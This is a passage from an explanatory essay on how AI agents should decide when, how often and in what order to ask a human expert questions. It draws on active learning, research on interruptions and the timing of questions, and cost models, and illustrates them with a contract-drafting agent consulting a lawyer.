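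The limit does more harm the further the real price is from that range. In the table, the net benefit is the total value of the answers minus the price of the questions.

| Real price per question | Questions worth asking | Net benefit of asking those | Net benefit of asking exactly three | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 7 | $671 | $574 | $97 |
| $42 | 5 | $495 | $484 | $11 |
| $70 | 3 | $400 | $400 | $0 |
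| $140 | 1 | $260 | $190 | $70 |

When a question costs $140, the agent wastes the lawyer's time only if it treats her limit of three questions as a quota. She doesn't require it to ask all three, so an agent that also knows the price would stop after one. When questions cost little, the limit blocks some that she would have been glad to answer, though in this contract those questions aren't worth much.

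In another contract, the four most valuable answers might be worth $5,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,500. A limit of three questions would then save the company a $42 interruption but cost it the $1,500 answer, for an average net loss of $1,458. The agent may also discover the gaps one at a time. If it has used its three questions by Monday, it can't ask one on Thursday that could prevent a mistake.

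A limit is safer than a price when the agent's estimates are poor. Suppose the agent believes that every answer is worth ten times its true value. At $42 a question, it would ask nine of the ten questions, for a net benefit of $392. With a limit of three, it would still pick the three most valuable questions, because overestimating every answer by the same factor doesn't change their ranking, and the net benefit would be $484. A limit also protects the lawyer from the fatigue that makes each further question more costly.

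It therefore makes sense to use both a price, to decide whether to ask, and a limit, in case the estimates are wrong. The limit should have an exception for mistakes above a certain size. It can also apply to average spending across many tasks, as in *Learning to Ask* (Kim, Li and Lee, 2026), so that an agent can ask nothing about an easy task and spend more on a hard one. One standard way to meet such a limit is to charge a price for asking and adjust it until average spending fits, so the two approaches are more similar than they seem.

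### Choosing examples for an expert to label

Researchers have studied a similar problem for decades in active learning, where a program learns to classify examples, such as documents or images, and chooses which ones a person should label. Suppose the company has 2,000 old contracts, and the agent needs to learn which liability clauses the lawyer would accept today. She can't read them all, but she might label 30. The agent would use those labels to judge the rest, so each answer can improve its decisions about many contracts.

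*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes the main ways to choose which examples to ask about. The simplest is uncertainty sampling, in which the program asks about the example it is least sure how to label. If there are two possible labels, that is the example for which the program's estimated probability of each label is closest to 50%. In one test, a program learned to tell messages about baseball from messages about hockey. After 30 labels, it was right 81% of the time with uncertainty sampling and 73% with randomly chosen messages.

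Query by committee uses several models instead of one. All of them fit the labels collected so far, and the expert is asked to label the remaining example on which their predictions differ most. If two models classify a clause as acceptable and a third classifies it as unacceptable, the lawyer's answer will rule out at least one of them. According to Settles, committees of only two or three models have worked well.

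Expected error reduction is the method closest to the value calculation for a single question. For each example it might ask about, the program retrains itself with each possible label in turn and estimates how many mistakes it would then make on all the other examples. It averages these estimates, weighted by how likely each label is, and asks about the example with the lowest average. This takes a lot of computing because the program has to retrain once for every possible answer to every possible question.

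The extra work addresses a weakness of uncertainty sampling. The clause the agent is most uncertain about might be one the company agreed to once, for a customer that no longer exists. The lawyer's answer would settle that clause but teach the agent almost nothing about the other 1,999 contracts. A remedy that takes less work is to multiply the uncertainty about each example by its similarity to the rest, so that the program favors examples that are both uncertain and common.

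### How seven answers can replace a hundred

Suppose the company accepts the lower liability cap on orders below a certain size, but nobody has written that size down. For any past order, the lawyer can say which cap was right. The agent needs a rule that is wrong for at most a small share ε of orders.

If the agent asks about randomly chosen orders, it learns only that the cutoff lies between the largest order with the lower cap and the smallest with the higher cap. With n random orders, roughly 1/n of all orders fall in that gap. To reach an error rate of ε, the agent therefore needs roughly 1/ε labels, or about 100 for an error rate of 1%.

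If the agent can choose which orders to ask about, it sorts them by size and asks about the one in the middle. If that order should have the lower cap, so should every smaller one, and the cutoff must be in the upper half. Each answer halves the range that could contain the cutoff, so the agent needs about log₂(1/ε) answers for an error rate of ε. That is seven answers for 1% and ten for 0.1%. With random selection, the agent would need about 1,000 answers to reach 0.1%.

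The saving depends on what the agent is trying to learn. Suppose instead that the company uses the lower cap only for orders within a narrow band of sizes, which contains 1% of all orders. Almost every answer will be "the higher cap", which rules out very little. The agent may need about 100 questions to find a single order inside the band, however cleverly it chooses them. It can then find both edges of the band by halving. If it hasn't found the band after 50 questions, it can't tell whether the band exists.

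*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, by Dasgupta, analyses how the number of labels needed depends on the distribution of examples, the correct rule and the required accuracy. Settles reports that even for rules that separate two classes with a straight line, the number of labels can grow as fast as 1/ε in the worst case, where ε is the allowed error rate. That is no better than ordinary learning. Yet he also cites a proof that some active learning methods should always do better in the limit. The narrow band example shows how both can be true. Finding the band takes about 100 questions however precisely the agent wants to locate its edges, so at very high accuracy the savings from halving outweigh those questions. An agent that can ask a lawyer only three questions per contract will not get close to that level of accuracy.

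Halving also relies on correct answers. If the lawyer is right 90% of the time and her mistakes are independent, the chance that all seven answers are right is 48%. One early mistake sends the agent into the wrong half of the range, where further questions can't find the true cutoff. The agent could repeat a question to check the answer, but a lawyer who misremembers the policy will probably give the same wrong answer again.

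An agent that can write sentences can simply ask the lawyer where the cutoff is. Settles describes similar research in which people labelled features instead of whole documents, for example by confirming that the word "puck" suggests hockey. People often found such questions much easier to answer, and in one study the program learned more from the answers than from labelled examples. But the lawyer may not know the cutoff, because people can often judge individual cases correctly by a rule they have never put into words. The agent then has to go back to asking about examples.

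### Experts who are slow, wrong or silent

Early research mostly counted labels, as if each took the same time and the expert always answered correctly. In 2008, Settles and colleagues tested the assumption about time against real annotation times from four data sets. In some fields, the times varied considerably from one example to the next, and methods that ignored this sometimes did no better than random selection. Times also differed between annotators. They trained a program to predict annotation times, and it was sometimes accurate after only a few examples.

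Using those predictions was harder. One method is to ask the questions that are most useful per minute of the expert's time. If the agent has 28 minutes of the lawyer's time left, two 14-minute questions worth $90 and $50 are a better choice than one 28-minute question worth $120. But Settles reports that on several language tasks, this method did not reliably beat random selection, even when the program knew the true costs. One likely difficulty is that a program's uncertainty is not measured in dollars, so dividing it by cost may not reflect what an answer is worth.

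More encouragingly, Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, found that active learning needed 77% fewer hours than random selection to reach 96.5% accuracy in labelling words by part of speech. They estimated these hours with a model of how long annotation takes, so the result depends on how well that model describes real annotators.

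In *CAL-Log*, Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya (2026) assume that labelling a text takes a fixed amount of effort plus an amount that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. On this assumption, going from ten pages to 100 adds about as much effort as going from one page to ten. For a busy lawyer, the fixed effort would include noticing the question and returning to work afterwards, which is a reason to ask a few substantial questions rather than many short ones.

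The agent can also limit the time for each answer. In *Towards Anytime Active Learning*, Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic let the program decide how long the expert spends on an example, which affects how reliable the label is. Suppose the lawyer is always right about the liability cap if she takes four minutes, but only 95% of the time if she takes one. The one-minute answer is worth $30 less. At $180 an hour, it saves only $9 of her time, so the agent should give her the four minutes. At $600 an hour, it saves $30, so the two options are equally good.

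Experts also make mistakes, ignore questions and charge different rates. Donmez and Carbonell addressed this in 2008 with proactive learning, in which the program chooses the expert as well as the question. At $140 a question, the contract agent should not ask the lawyer about the cap. But an answer from a paralegal who is right 90% of the time would be worth $60, so if asking him costs $15, the net gain is $45. If he ignores half of the agent's messages, the question is worth only $30 on average, and the messages he ignores still take some of his attention.

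In a later paper, *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, the program tracks how likely each label is to be correct as it decides whom to ask next, so it can weigh asking a new question against getting a second opinion on an old one. Settles points out an open problem in estimating people's reliability, which may change as they gain experience or get tired. An estimate based on the lawyer's first ten answers may be too high by the fiftieth.

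Experience also affects which questions suit a person. Settles describes a study of a rare language in which an expert worked more efficiently on cases where the program's confidence was low, while a novice did better with randomly chosen passages. The study had only one expert and one novice, but the result seems plausible because low-confidence cases are often hard for beginners too.

### Ask about typical cases when there are few questions

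Uncertainty sampling is unreliable at the start. A program that has only five labeled examples has little basis for judging which others are hard, so its uncertainty estimates are mostly noise.

*Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) proposes the opposite strategy for very small budgets, which is to ask about typical examples. Its method, TypiClust, learns without labels which images resemble each other and sorts them into clusters. It then takes the largest clusters that contain no labelled image yet and asks about the most typical image in each, meaning the one closest to its neighbours. Without the clusters, the program could use its whole budget on one kind of picture, because the most typical images tend to be nearly identical. With few labels, TypiClust did far better than methods based on uncertainty.

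The advantage reverses as the budget grows. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) tests a version of TypiClust that always picks the least typical image. This version beat random selection when labels were plentiful, though it was not among the best methods. There is no known general rule for how many labels it takes to reverse the advantage, so the paper introduces SelectAL, which chooses between the two kinds of strategy for each problem and budget. SelectAL made the same choices when the researchers swapped each strategy for another of the same kind.

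If the lawyer will look at only five old contracts, the agent should therefore group the 2,000 contracts by type, show her an ordinary one from each of the five largest groups, and leave the unusual ones for later. This advice is less certain for a language model than for an image classifier that starts with no labels, because the language model's training has already covered a good deal about contracts. If it can already recognize ordinary clauses, it may be able to skip the typical cases and ask about the company's peculiarities straight away.

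### Answers that outlast the model

A company may replace its language model every few months and will not want to ask the lawyer everything again, but with active learning it may have to. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) tested standard methods on classifying texts and labelling words. The benefits varied from one data set to another, and early success did not guarantee later success. A new model trained on examples selected by a different model often did worse than one trained on the same number of random examples, because the selected examples targeted the first model's weaknesses, which differed from the new model's.

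Later work on transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, is more positive. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) concludes that reusing such examples from one transformer to another is generally reasonable. On most data sets, though, the transfer worked for some combinations and failed for others. It tended to work better when the two models would have chosen similar examples in a similar order.

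Answers written as rules should be less fragile than labelled examples. If the lawyer writes that orders below $50,000 get the lower cap, any model that reads English can use the rule, regardless of which cases the previous model was uncertain about. The company can also correct the rule by changing one number, instead of finding and relabelling every example that depends on that number.

### Language models that ask a stronger model

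Language models do not ration their questions well without training. Kim and colleagues let small models consult a larger one on mathematics and programming problems. Each small model could ask once per problem, and the larger model saw only the question it was asked. The small models did not consistently ask more often about harder problems, and often asked less. In many cases, asking lowered their accuracy on the problems where they chose to ask. Many of their questions also left out information that the larger model needed, as if the agent had asked the lawyer "Which cap?" without naming the contract.

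Kim and colleagues then trained a model in three stages. In the first, the model attempted each problem 16 times alone, and they rewarded it for asking only about problems it had solved no more than 12 times. In the second, they trained a separate model to write the questions, rewarding it only if the question made sense by itself, the reply stayed within a length limit and the final answer was right. In the third, the problem-solving model practised the whole process. The resulting system gave better accuracy for the money than existing ways of dividing work between two models, and it also worked with other advisers without more training.

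The price in this experiment is a fee for the text the two models exchange. For the contract agent, the lawyer's recovery time matters most, and it does not depend on the length of her reply. The first stage would still be useful, because the company could find out which tasks the agent fails alone before taking any of the lawyer's time.

### One consultation, many decisions

Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SynAct*, go further and turn the expert's answers into rules. They distinguish slips that an agent can fix by trying again from gaps in its knowledge. They look for these gaps in individual decisions, because the outcome of a 17-step run may depend on only one or two steps.

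The agent attempts each training task eight times. A program then looks for points at which several attempts reached the same situation but took different actions, and measures how far the action explains the end result. The measure is called mutual information:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

Here A is the action, O is the end result, and H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for the lawyer's eight interpretations. Suppose four of eight drafts use one liability cap, four use another, and the finished contracts are otherwise identical. Knowing the cap then removes all uncertainty about which contract results, so the decision scores 1 bit. If the agent writes the delivery terms first in half the drafts and the payment terms first in the other half, but all the finished contracts are identical, the choice of order scores zero. An agent that looked only for disagreement between its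 attempts would rate the two decisions equally.

The program doesn't need to be told which result is correct, and the score is still useful when all eight attempts fail, provided they fail in different ways. But the program cannot detect a mistake that the agent makes every time. A contract agent that always writes in the more likely cap would never raise the cap with the lawyer this way, even though it is only 80% sure. The program also excludes any action that only one of the eight attempts took, so an action that the agent has a 10% chance of taking on each attempt has only a 19% chance of being included.

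The expert receives the highest-scoring decisions in a single message and replies with a rule of two to four lines and a description of the mistake it should prevent. The agent first attempts each new task without the rule. If it fails and a check finds that mistake in the attempt, the agent tries once more with the rule. In later rounds, the agent repeats the training tasks using the rule, and the expert revises the rule in one message per round.

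Liu and colleagues tested this with four small and medium-sized models on database queries, a crafting game, computer commands and customer service. Success rates rose in all 16 combinations of model and task, by an average of 8.3 percentage points after one round and 11.7 in the best round. The first figure is fairer, because picking the best round afterwards favours lucky results, and the models' unaided scores varied by 3.4 to 8.5 points between measurements. Four other methods that collect lessons from an agent's experience were tested with the same expert, and the best of them in each combination gained an average of 4.4 points.

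In the tests, the agent stopped when the benchmark confirmed that its first attempt was correct, so the rules could never undo a success. That would be hard to reproduce in a legal department, where nobody grades the agent's work on a contract before the lawyer reads it. When the researchers applied the rules to every database task, including those already solved, the rules turned 32 to 36 successes into failures. A company that uses such rules should therefore test them on old contracts with known answers.

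The evidence is mixed on whether it matters which decisions the expert sees. In one comparison, choosing decisions by mutual information produced a gain of 12.5 points, compared with 8.2 for choosing them at random. Under the paper's final test procedure, however, the gains after one round were too similar to tell apart. The choice seemed to matter more when the expert helped with individual tasks instead of writing a rule. For individual tasks, mutual information or a version of it that also used the rule was the best way to choose tasks in 15 of 16 combinations.

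Claude Opus, a strong language model, played the expert throughout, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether a person would write the same rules. They also count each message as one call, however many decisions the expert has to read in it. If the agent sent the lawyer 50 decisions and she spent two minutes on each, that one call would take 100 minutes and cost $300 at $180 an hour. But most of the benefit came from the highest-scoring tenth of the decisions, and reading only those five would take her ten minutes and cost $30. If the resulting rule prevented even one $600 redraft, it would save far more than that.

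### When too few questions lead to disaster

All these methods allow some mistakes while the agent learns. That is reasonable if a mistake means a $600 redraft, but not if a single one could bankrupt the company or kill a patient.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a long series of decisions, each with some chance of irreparable harm. Before each decision, the agent can ask a mentor what to do. It never sees how dangerous its own choices were, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. They prove that if the share of decisions the agent asks about shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows, disaster becomes almost certain in the worst case. This holds even if the mentor would never cause a disaster.

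The proof uses many kinds of situation, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help in another. Suppose an agent faces a million decisions spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of situation and asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 kinds. If it guesses wrong in half of those, it makes 450,000 wrong decisions. In a version of the proof's construction with these numbers, each wrong decision has an average chance of disaster of one in 40,000, but the chance of avoiding disaster in all 450,000 is about one in 77,000.

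The agent can safely ask less often if what it learns in one situation carries over to others. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a very similar one, and that the mentor follows a rule simple enough that a program could learn it from examples if mistakes were harmless. A single cutoff by order size is simple enough if the orders are not concentrated on a few sizes chosen to cause trouble. Under these assumptions, both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor fall towards zero.

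Their algorithm mostly follows whichever rule has agreed best with the mentor so far. Before taking an action, it asks for help if the mentor has never chosen that action in a similar enough situation. It also occasionally asks at random, even in familiar situations, to check that it is following the right rule.

The guaranteed decline in the rate of asking is very slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the proven upper limit on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of decisions. With one number, such as order size, the series of decisions has to be 64 times as long for the guaranteed rate to halve. With ten, it has to be more than four trillion times as long. An agent may need far fewer questions in practice. The theorem shows that a safe decline is possible in principle, but it doesn't give a schedule that a company could adopt.

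The assumption that similar situations need similar treatment can also fail. If the law forbids the lower cap on orders above $50,000, an order of $50,100 may look almost identical to one of $49,900 but need the opposite treatment. Plaut and colleagues prove that without an assumption of this kind, the agent might have to avoid mistakes altogether, which would require asking too often. The agent should therefore keep asking about orders near a legal limit, however familiar they look, unless it already knows the limit.

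The first paper deals only with avoiding disaster, which an agent could do without being useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to do their work well, in settings where one action can permanently rule out others. It proves that under similar assumptions, an agent can come close to the mentor's performance while asking less and less often. Both papers measure the agent against the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor will be careless too. They also assume that the mentor always answers, so their results don't cover a lawyer who has muted the agent's messages.

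A company can reduce questions in stages as evidence accumulates. Suppose the lawyer has confirmed the cap in 100 contracts and the agent's own choice was right every time. An agent with a 3% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right, so the true rate is probably lower. Even at 3%, if a mistake means a $600 redraft, guessing costs an average of $18 per contract, which is less than the $42 cost of a question. The agent can therefore have the lawyer check a sample instead of asking her about every contract. This applies only to contracts like those 100, so the agent should still ask her about the first contract under foreign law.

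If a wrong cap could cost $100,000, the same 100 successes would prove very little. A 3% error rate would cost $3,000 per contract on average, and at $42 a question the break-even rate is 0.042%. The company would need about 7,100 correct choices in a row to be equally confident that the agent's error rate was below that. Few legal departments handle that many similar contracts, so questions about mistakes of this size should not count towards the agent's limit.

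## Choosing when to search, when to ask and whose question comes first

A question can be worth asking and still come at the wrong time. If the agent asks about the liability cap after drafting the whole contract, it may have to redo part of the draft. If it asks while the lawyer is in the middle of the lease, she has to find her place again. And when several agents have questions for her at once, answering one keeps the others waiting.

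### How long an answer stays useful

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measures how quickly an answer loses its value while an agent works. The researchers used 84 versions of tasks from three benchmarks, with each version missing some information from the original task. In some runs, the agent had the full instructions from the start. In others, it never received the missing information, or received it partway through in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format". The message came after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the same model needed with full instructions.

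The agents could not ask questions in these runs, so the results show how much an answer helps at each point, not whether an agent would have known to ask for it. Each model tried each version three times per condition, for more than 6,000 runs in total. A case (one model on one version) counts as a success if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

The table gives success rates for two of the benchmarks, MCP-Atlas (short tasks with software tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to computer code). A goal is what the user wants the agent to produce, an input is the data it should use, and a constraint is a rule or limit it must follow.

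| Benchmark and missing information | Cases | Never | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 23 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
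| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

On MCP-Atlas, a missing goal did almost no harm if the agent learned it early, but learning it 70% of the way through no longer helped. The success rate fell from 0.78 to 0.50, or from 14 successes to nine in 18 cases. Those cases may come from as few as five tasks, because up to four models attempted each task.

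The paper also concludes that missing inputs keep their value until about halfway through a task, but there is very little evidence for this. When agents received the information 30% or 50% of the way through, they succeeded in ten of 28 cases, about one more than they would have without it.

Late answers were much more useful in code repair. Supplying the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, perhaps because an agent can rewrite a few lines of code once it knows what they should do. But some of these tasks took only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment.

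Constraints are an exception on MCP-Atlas, where even full instructions didn't raise the success rate, so timing couldn't matter. In code repair, a constraint helped whenever it arrived, but it helped less when it arrived later. The third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, simulates office work and was too hard to show much. Even with full instructions, agents succeeded in only 20% of the 65 cases with a missing goal and in none of the 15 with a missing constraint.

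In most of the paper's results, an answer that arrives after the midpoint does not leave an agent worse off than no answer at all, although the abstract says it does. Across all benchmarks and kinds of information, only six of the 22 success rates for answers given 70% or 90% of the way through a task are lower than the rate without an answer. A late answer can still do harm. In one office task, agents learned halfway through that all figures should be in thousands, and some introduced rounding errors when they converted what they had already written.

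In 300 further sessions of office tasks, three models from late 2025 were warned that information might be missing and could decide when to ask a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Judging mainly by the MCP-Atlas results, that seems late to ask about a missing goal, but on these office tasks the timing of an answer about the goal had made no clear difference.

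It seems safest for the contract agent to ask first about anything that affects the whole job, such as whether the lawyer wants a new contract or an amendment to the old one, and about rules it could break anywhere in the draft. It can wait to ask about the liability cap until it reaches the clauses that depend on it.

### Natural breaks in the expert's work

Some moments in the lawyer's day are also better times to ask a question than others. The gap between two tasks should be one of the better ones, because a person who has just finished a task no longer needs the mental resources it took up and hasn't yet committed them to the next (Bailey and Konstan, 2006).

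Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?*, tested whether breaks between the steps of a task are also good moments to interrupt. They asked 25 people to watch recordings of computer work and note where one step ended and the next began. Then they gave 16 students three kinds of task: correcting a document, summarising a video clip and finding a publication on the web. A full-screen window interrupted them with a news item and a question about it. The window appeared at a break that most observers had noted, in the middle of a step, or at a random moment, and in some tasks it didn't appear.

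The students were 56% more annoyed when the window appeared in the middle of a step than when it appeared at a break. (The difference also appears in the paper as a 56% reduction, but a 56% rise corresponds to a 36% fall.) They rated the program as 43% more respectful of their work when it waited for a break. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly students returned to them. The software recorded times only to the second and could have missed small differences, but a saving of several minutes would have been hard to miss in tasks this short.

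This is consistent with the estimate that asking the lawyer between two pieces of work saves $30 of recovery time. The students still had to return to the same task after the interruption, while a lawyer who has finished one document and not opened the next has no task to resume. A pause between two clauses of the lease is more like the students' breaks, so waiting for one may make the question less annoying without saving her time.

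Tanaka, Taatgen and colleagues (2014), in *Resumption Lag at Interruptible Timing might not be short in Actual Environment*, studied 16 office workers for 14 days each. A window popped up when a worker switched programs or after more than five minutes in the same program. Workers rated how interruptible they were from 1 to 5, and the software measured the time until their next action. That time averaged 3.8 seconds after an interruption at a switch and 4.6 seconds after one in the middle of work.

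So far, this supports the idea of natural breaks, but the lag was shortest, at 3.8 seconds, at the moments workers rated least interruptible. At the two highest ratings, it was 4.5 and 4.3 seconds. Tanaka and colleagues speculate that people who are absorbed in their work hurry back to it, while people who don't mind an interruption are in no rush. If so, a quick return can mean the question was badly timed. The differences are also tiny, since at $180 an hour, 0.8 seconds of the lawyer's time is worth four cents.

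In a more recent study, *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 15 professional developers an AI assistant that offered suggestions about code quality, and followed them for five days. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at the end of a piece of work, such as after a commit, when a programmer records finished changes in the project's history. They dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task, such as just after they had declined an edit by the AI. These suggestions were offers of help, not questions, and someone who has just declined an AI's edit may have reasons other than the timing to dismiss its next suggestion.

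### Saving questions for one message

Agents that wait for a break can send their questions together. Suppose the lawyer takes four minutes to notice and answer each of five questions, and needs another ten minutes to recover from each interruption. If the questions arrive separately, they take 70 minutes of her time, or $210 at $180 an hour. In a single message, they take 30 minutes, or $90. Batching them saves $120 of her time, which is worthwhile if the delay and any work the agents have to redo cost less than that.

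This saving depends on the lawyer working undisturbed until the batch arrives, which some people may not do. In *Notifications and Awareness*, Iqbal and Horvitz recorded the computer use of 20 Microsoft employees for two weeks and had them turn off email alerts in the second. Twelve then opened their email program 41% less often on average. The other eight opened it more than twice as often on average, and some may have been checking for missed messages.

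Of the 18 employees who answered a survey afterwards, 17 wanted their alerts back. Some admitted they got more done without alerts but disliked falling behind on messages. All the employees had used alerts before the study, so people who prefer silence were probably underrepresented.

Iqbal and Horvitz suggest that users should be able to set a maximum delay for alerts. Adamczyk and Bailey propose that software look for a good moment to deliver an urgent message within its time limit. An agent could likewise give each question a deadline, such as when the agent will run out of work that doesn't depend on the answer. It would send the batch at the lawyer's next natural break or at the earliest deadline, whichever came first. A question about a task's goal would have a deadline near the start, so it would rarely wait long.

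### How many searches to try before asking

While a question waits, the agent can look for the answer itself. Wang and colleagues calculate when it should. They divide time into periods, in each of which an agent can either search the records once or do one unit of independent work, meaning work that doesn't depend on the missing fact. The person is available in each period with probability a and can then answer one question. The model has four costs:

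- w for each period in which a task remains unfinished
- c for each search
- κ for each question the agent sends, which represents the interruption
- η for each answer, which represents the time the person spends on it

Suppose the fact is in the records with probability p, and if it is there, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

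q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

The top of the fraction is the chance that the fact is in the records, k searches miss it and the next one finds it. The bottom is the chance that k searches fail, either because the fact isn't in the records or because they miss it.

In the paper's example, the agent has no other work left. A period of delay costs 1, an answer costs 1 and a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time. There is a 60% chance that the fact is in the records, and if it is, a search finds it half the time.

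| Failed searches so far | Chance that the fact is in the records | Chance that the next search finds it | Highest κ at which the agent should ask now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 1.60 |
| 1 | 43% | 21% | 3.06 |
| 2 | 27% | 14% | 5.96 |
| 3 | 16% | 8% | 11.72 |
| 4 | 9% | 4% | 23.00 |
| 5 | 4% | 2% | 46.13 |
| 6 | 2% | 1% | 93.07 |

The agent should ask immediately if the penalty for an interruption is 1.5. It should search once before asking if the penalty is 3, three times if it is 8, and six times if it is 60.

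To apply this to the lawyer, let one unit be $12, the cost of four minutes of noticing and answering at $180 an hour. A period of delay then also costs $12, and a search costs $1.20. Ten minutes of recovery costs $30, or 2.5 units, so the agent should search once before asking. If recovery takes 15 minutes, it should search twice. If the agent can reach her between two documents, she needs no recovery time, so it should ask right away.

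Once the agent has asked, another search is worthwhile while the person is unavailable, as long as

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

A successful search would save the amount in brackets, which covers the cost of the answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. In the example this amount is 3, so the agent should keep searching while its chance of success is above 3.3%, which is until five searches have failed. The interruption cost doesn't appear in this condition because the agent can't recover it after sending the question. When the interruption cost is 60, the agent therefore searches six times before asking, one more than it would if the question were already waiting.

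### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues show that it can be right for an agent to ask its question right away, even when it has plenty of other work. In their example, a single search settles whether the fact is in the records, there is a 50% chance that it is, and an interruption costs 1. The other values stay the same. The table gives the expected total cost of each choice.

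| Independent work left | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the person is away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

When the agent has no other work, it should search first, because the search may make the question unnecessary. When it has one unit of work left, it should ask first. That unit adds an average of 0.50 periods if the agent searches first, because half the time the search succeeds and the agent still needs another period to do the work. It adds only 0.25 periods if the agent asks first. If the person is available, she answers while the agent works, so the work takes no extra time.

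The contract agent should therefore ask about the cap while it still has delivery and payment terms to draft. If it waits until only the liability clause is left, it will have no other work to do until the lawyer replies, so searching the old contracts becomes more attractive.

In the paper's example, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% because of the extra work. In single-task tests where agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work also raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings.

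### Letting an agent withdraw its question

Asking first costs only 3.55 in that example because the agent can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In some systems, an agent that has asked must wait for the reply. Asking first would then cost 4.00, so the agent should search first, at a cost of 3.60.

The option to withdraw thus lowers the total cost by 0.05. Finishing sooner lowers it by 0.75 and searching less by 0.05, but extra questions raise it by 0.50 and extra answers by 0.25. The person answers more often, even though the agent can withdraw its questions, because the agent now sends a question every time instead of half the time.

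This makes the lawyer worse off. Her share of the cost, which consists of interruptions and answers, rises from 1.00 to 1.75, while the total falls by only about 1%. Even that saving disappears if the true cost of an interruption is above 1.1 instead of 1, in which case the agent should search first. A company that slightly underestimates recovery time could therefore send its lawyer many more questions and gain nothing.

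Withdrawal looks better in the paper's wider tests. In single-task settings with repeated searches, it always lowered the total cost, by averages of 1.9% to 6.6%, and it raised the number of answers in only 19% to 40% of settings. Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody should judge an agent solely by how rarely it asks. That is sound as long as the interruption cost includes everything the question costs the expert.

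### When several agents need the same person

Suppose the lawyer can answer one question in each period and several agents are waiting. Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated from each task alone, such as one based on its urgency and how likely a search is to succeed, always gives the right order for answering their questions.

The proof uses three tasks with no independent work left. A single search, which costs 0.01, shows whether a task's missing fact is in the records. A question costs 0.10, including the answer.

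| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the fact is in the records |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B waiting, the lawyer should answer A first because that gives the lower expected cost. The first period costs 5.11 whichever question she answers, which covers the delay to both tasks, one question and one search. If she answers A while B's agent searches, the search fails 90% of the time, and B then costs another 1.10, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 6.10. If she answers B while A's agent searches, the search fails 25% of the time, and A then costs another 4.10, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.10 = 6.135.

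Adding C raises the cost of the first period to 5.61. If the lawyer answers A, B's search has a 90% chance of failing, which would leave both B and C for her. B and C together cost another 2.20, and C alone costs 0.60, so the expected total is 5.61 + 0.9 × 2.20 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 7.65. If she answers B instead, A's search has a 75% chance of succeeding, which would leave only C. A and C together cost another 5.20, so the expected total is 5.61 + 0.25 × 5.20 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 7.36.

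She should now answer B first, although nothing about A or B has changed. A's agent can probably manage without her, and that matters more now that a third task is waiting.

Such reversals are rare. In 3,942 randomly generated sets of three tasks, adding the third reversed the order of the other two in 80 cases, or 2%, and changed the best decision in 32. A simple score would usually put the questions in the right order, at least for sets of three.

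### The price of shared attention

The exact solution soon becomes too large to compute, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore solve only single tasks and pairs. Let Vᵢ be the lowest expected cost of task i when it has a person to itself, and Vᵢⱼ the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j when they share one person. The pairwise price of shared attention is

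Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

When two tasks depend on the same expert, their total delay cost can rise. Suppose a lawyer is available half the time, two agents have no other work, and only she can answer their questions. Each period of delay costs 4 for one task and 1 for the other. She should answer the more urgent question first. The less urgent task then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the lawyer adds 2 to the total delay cost.

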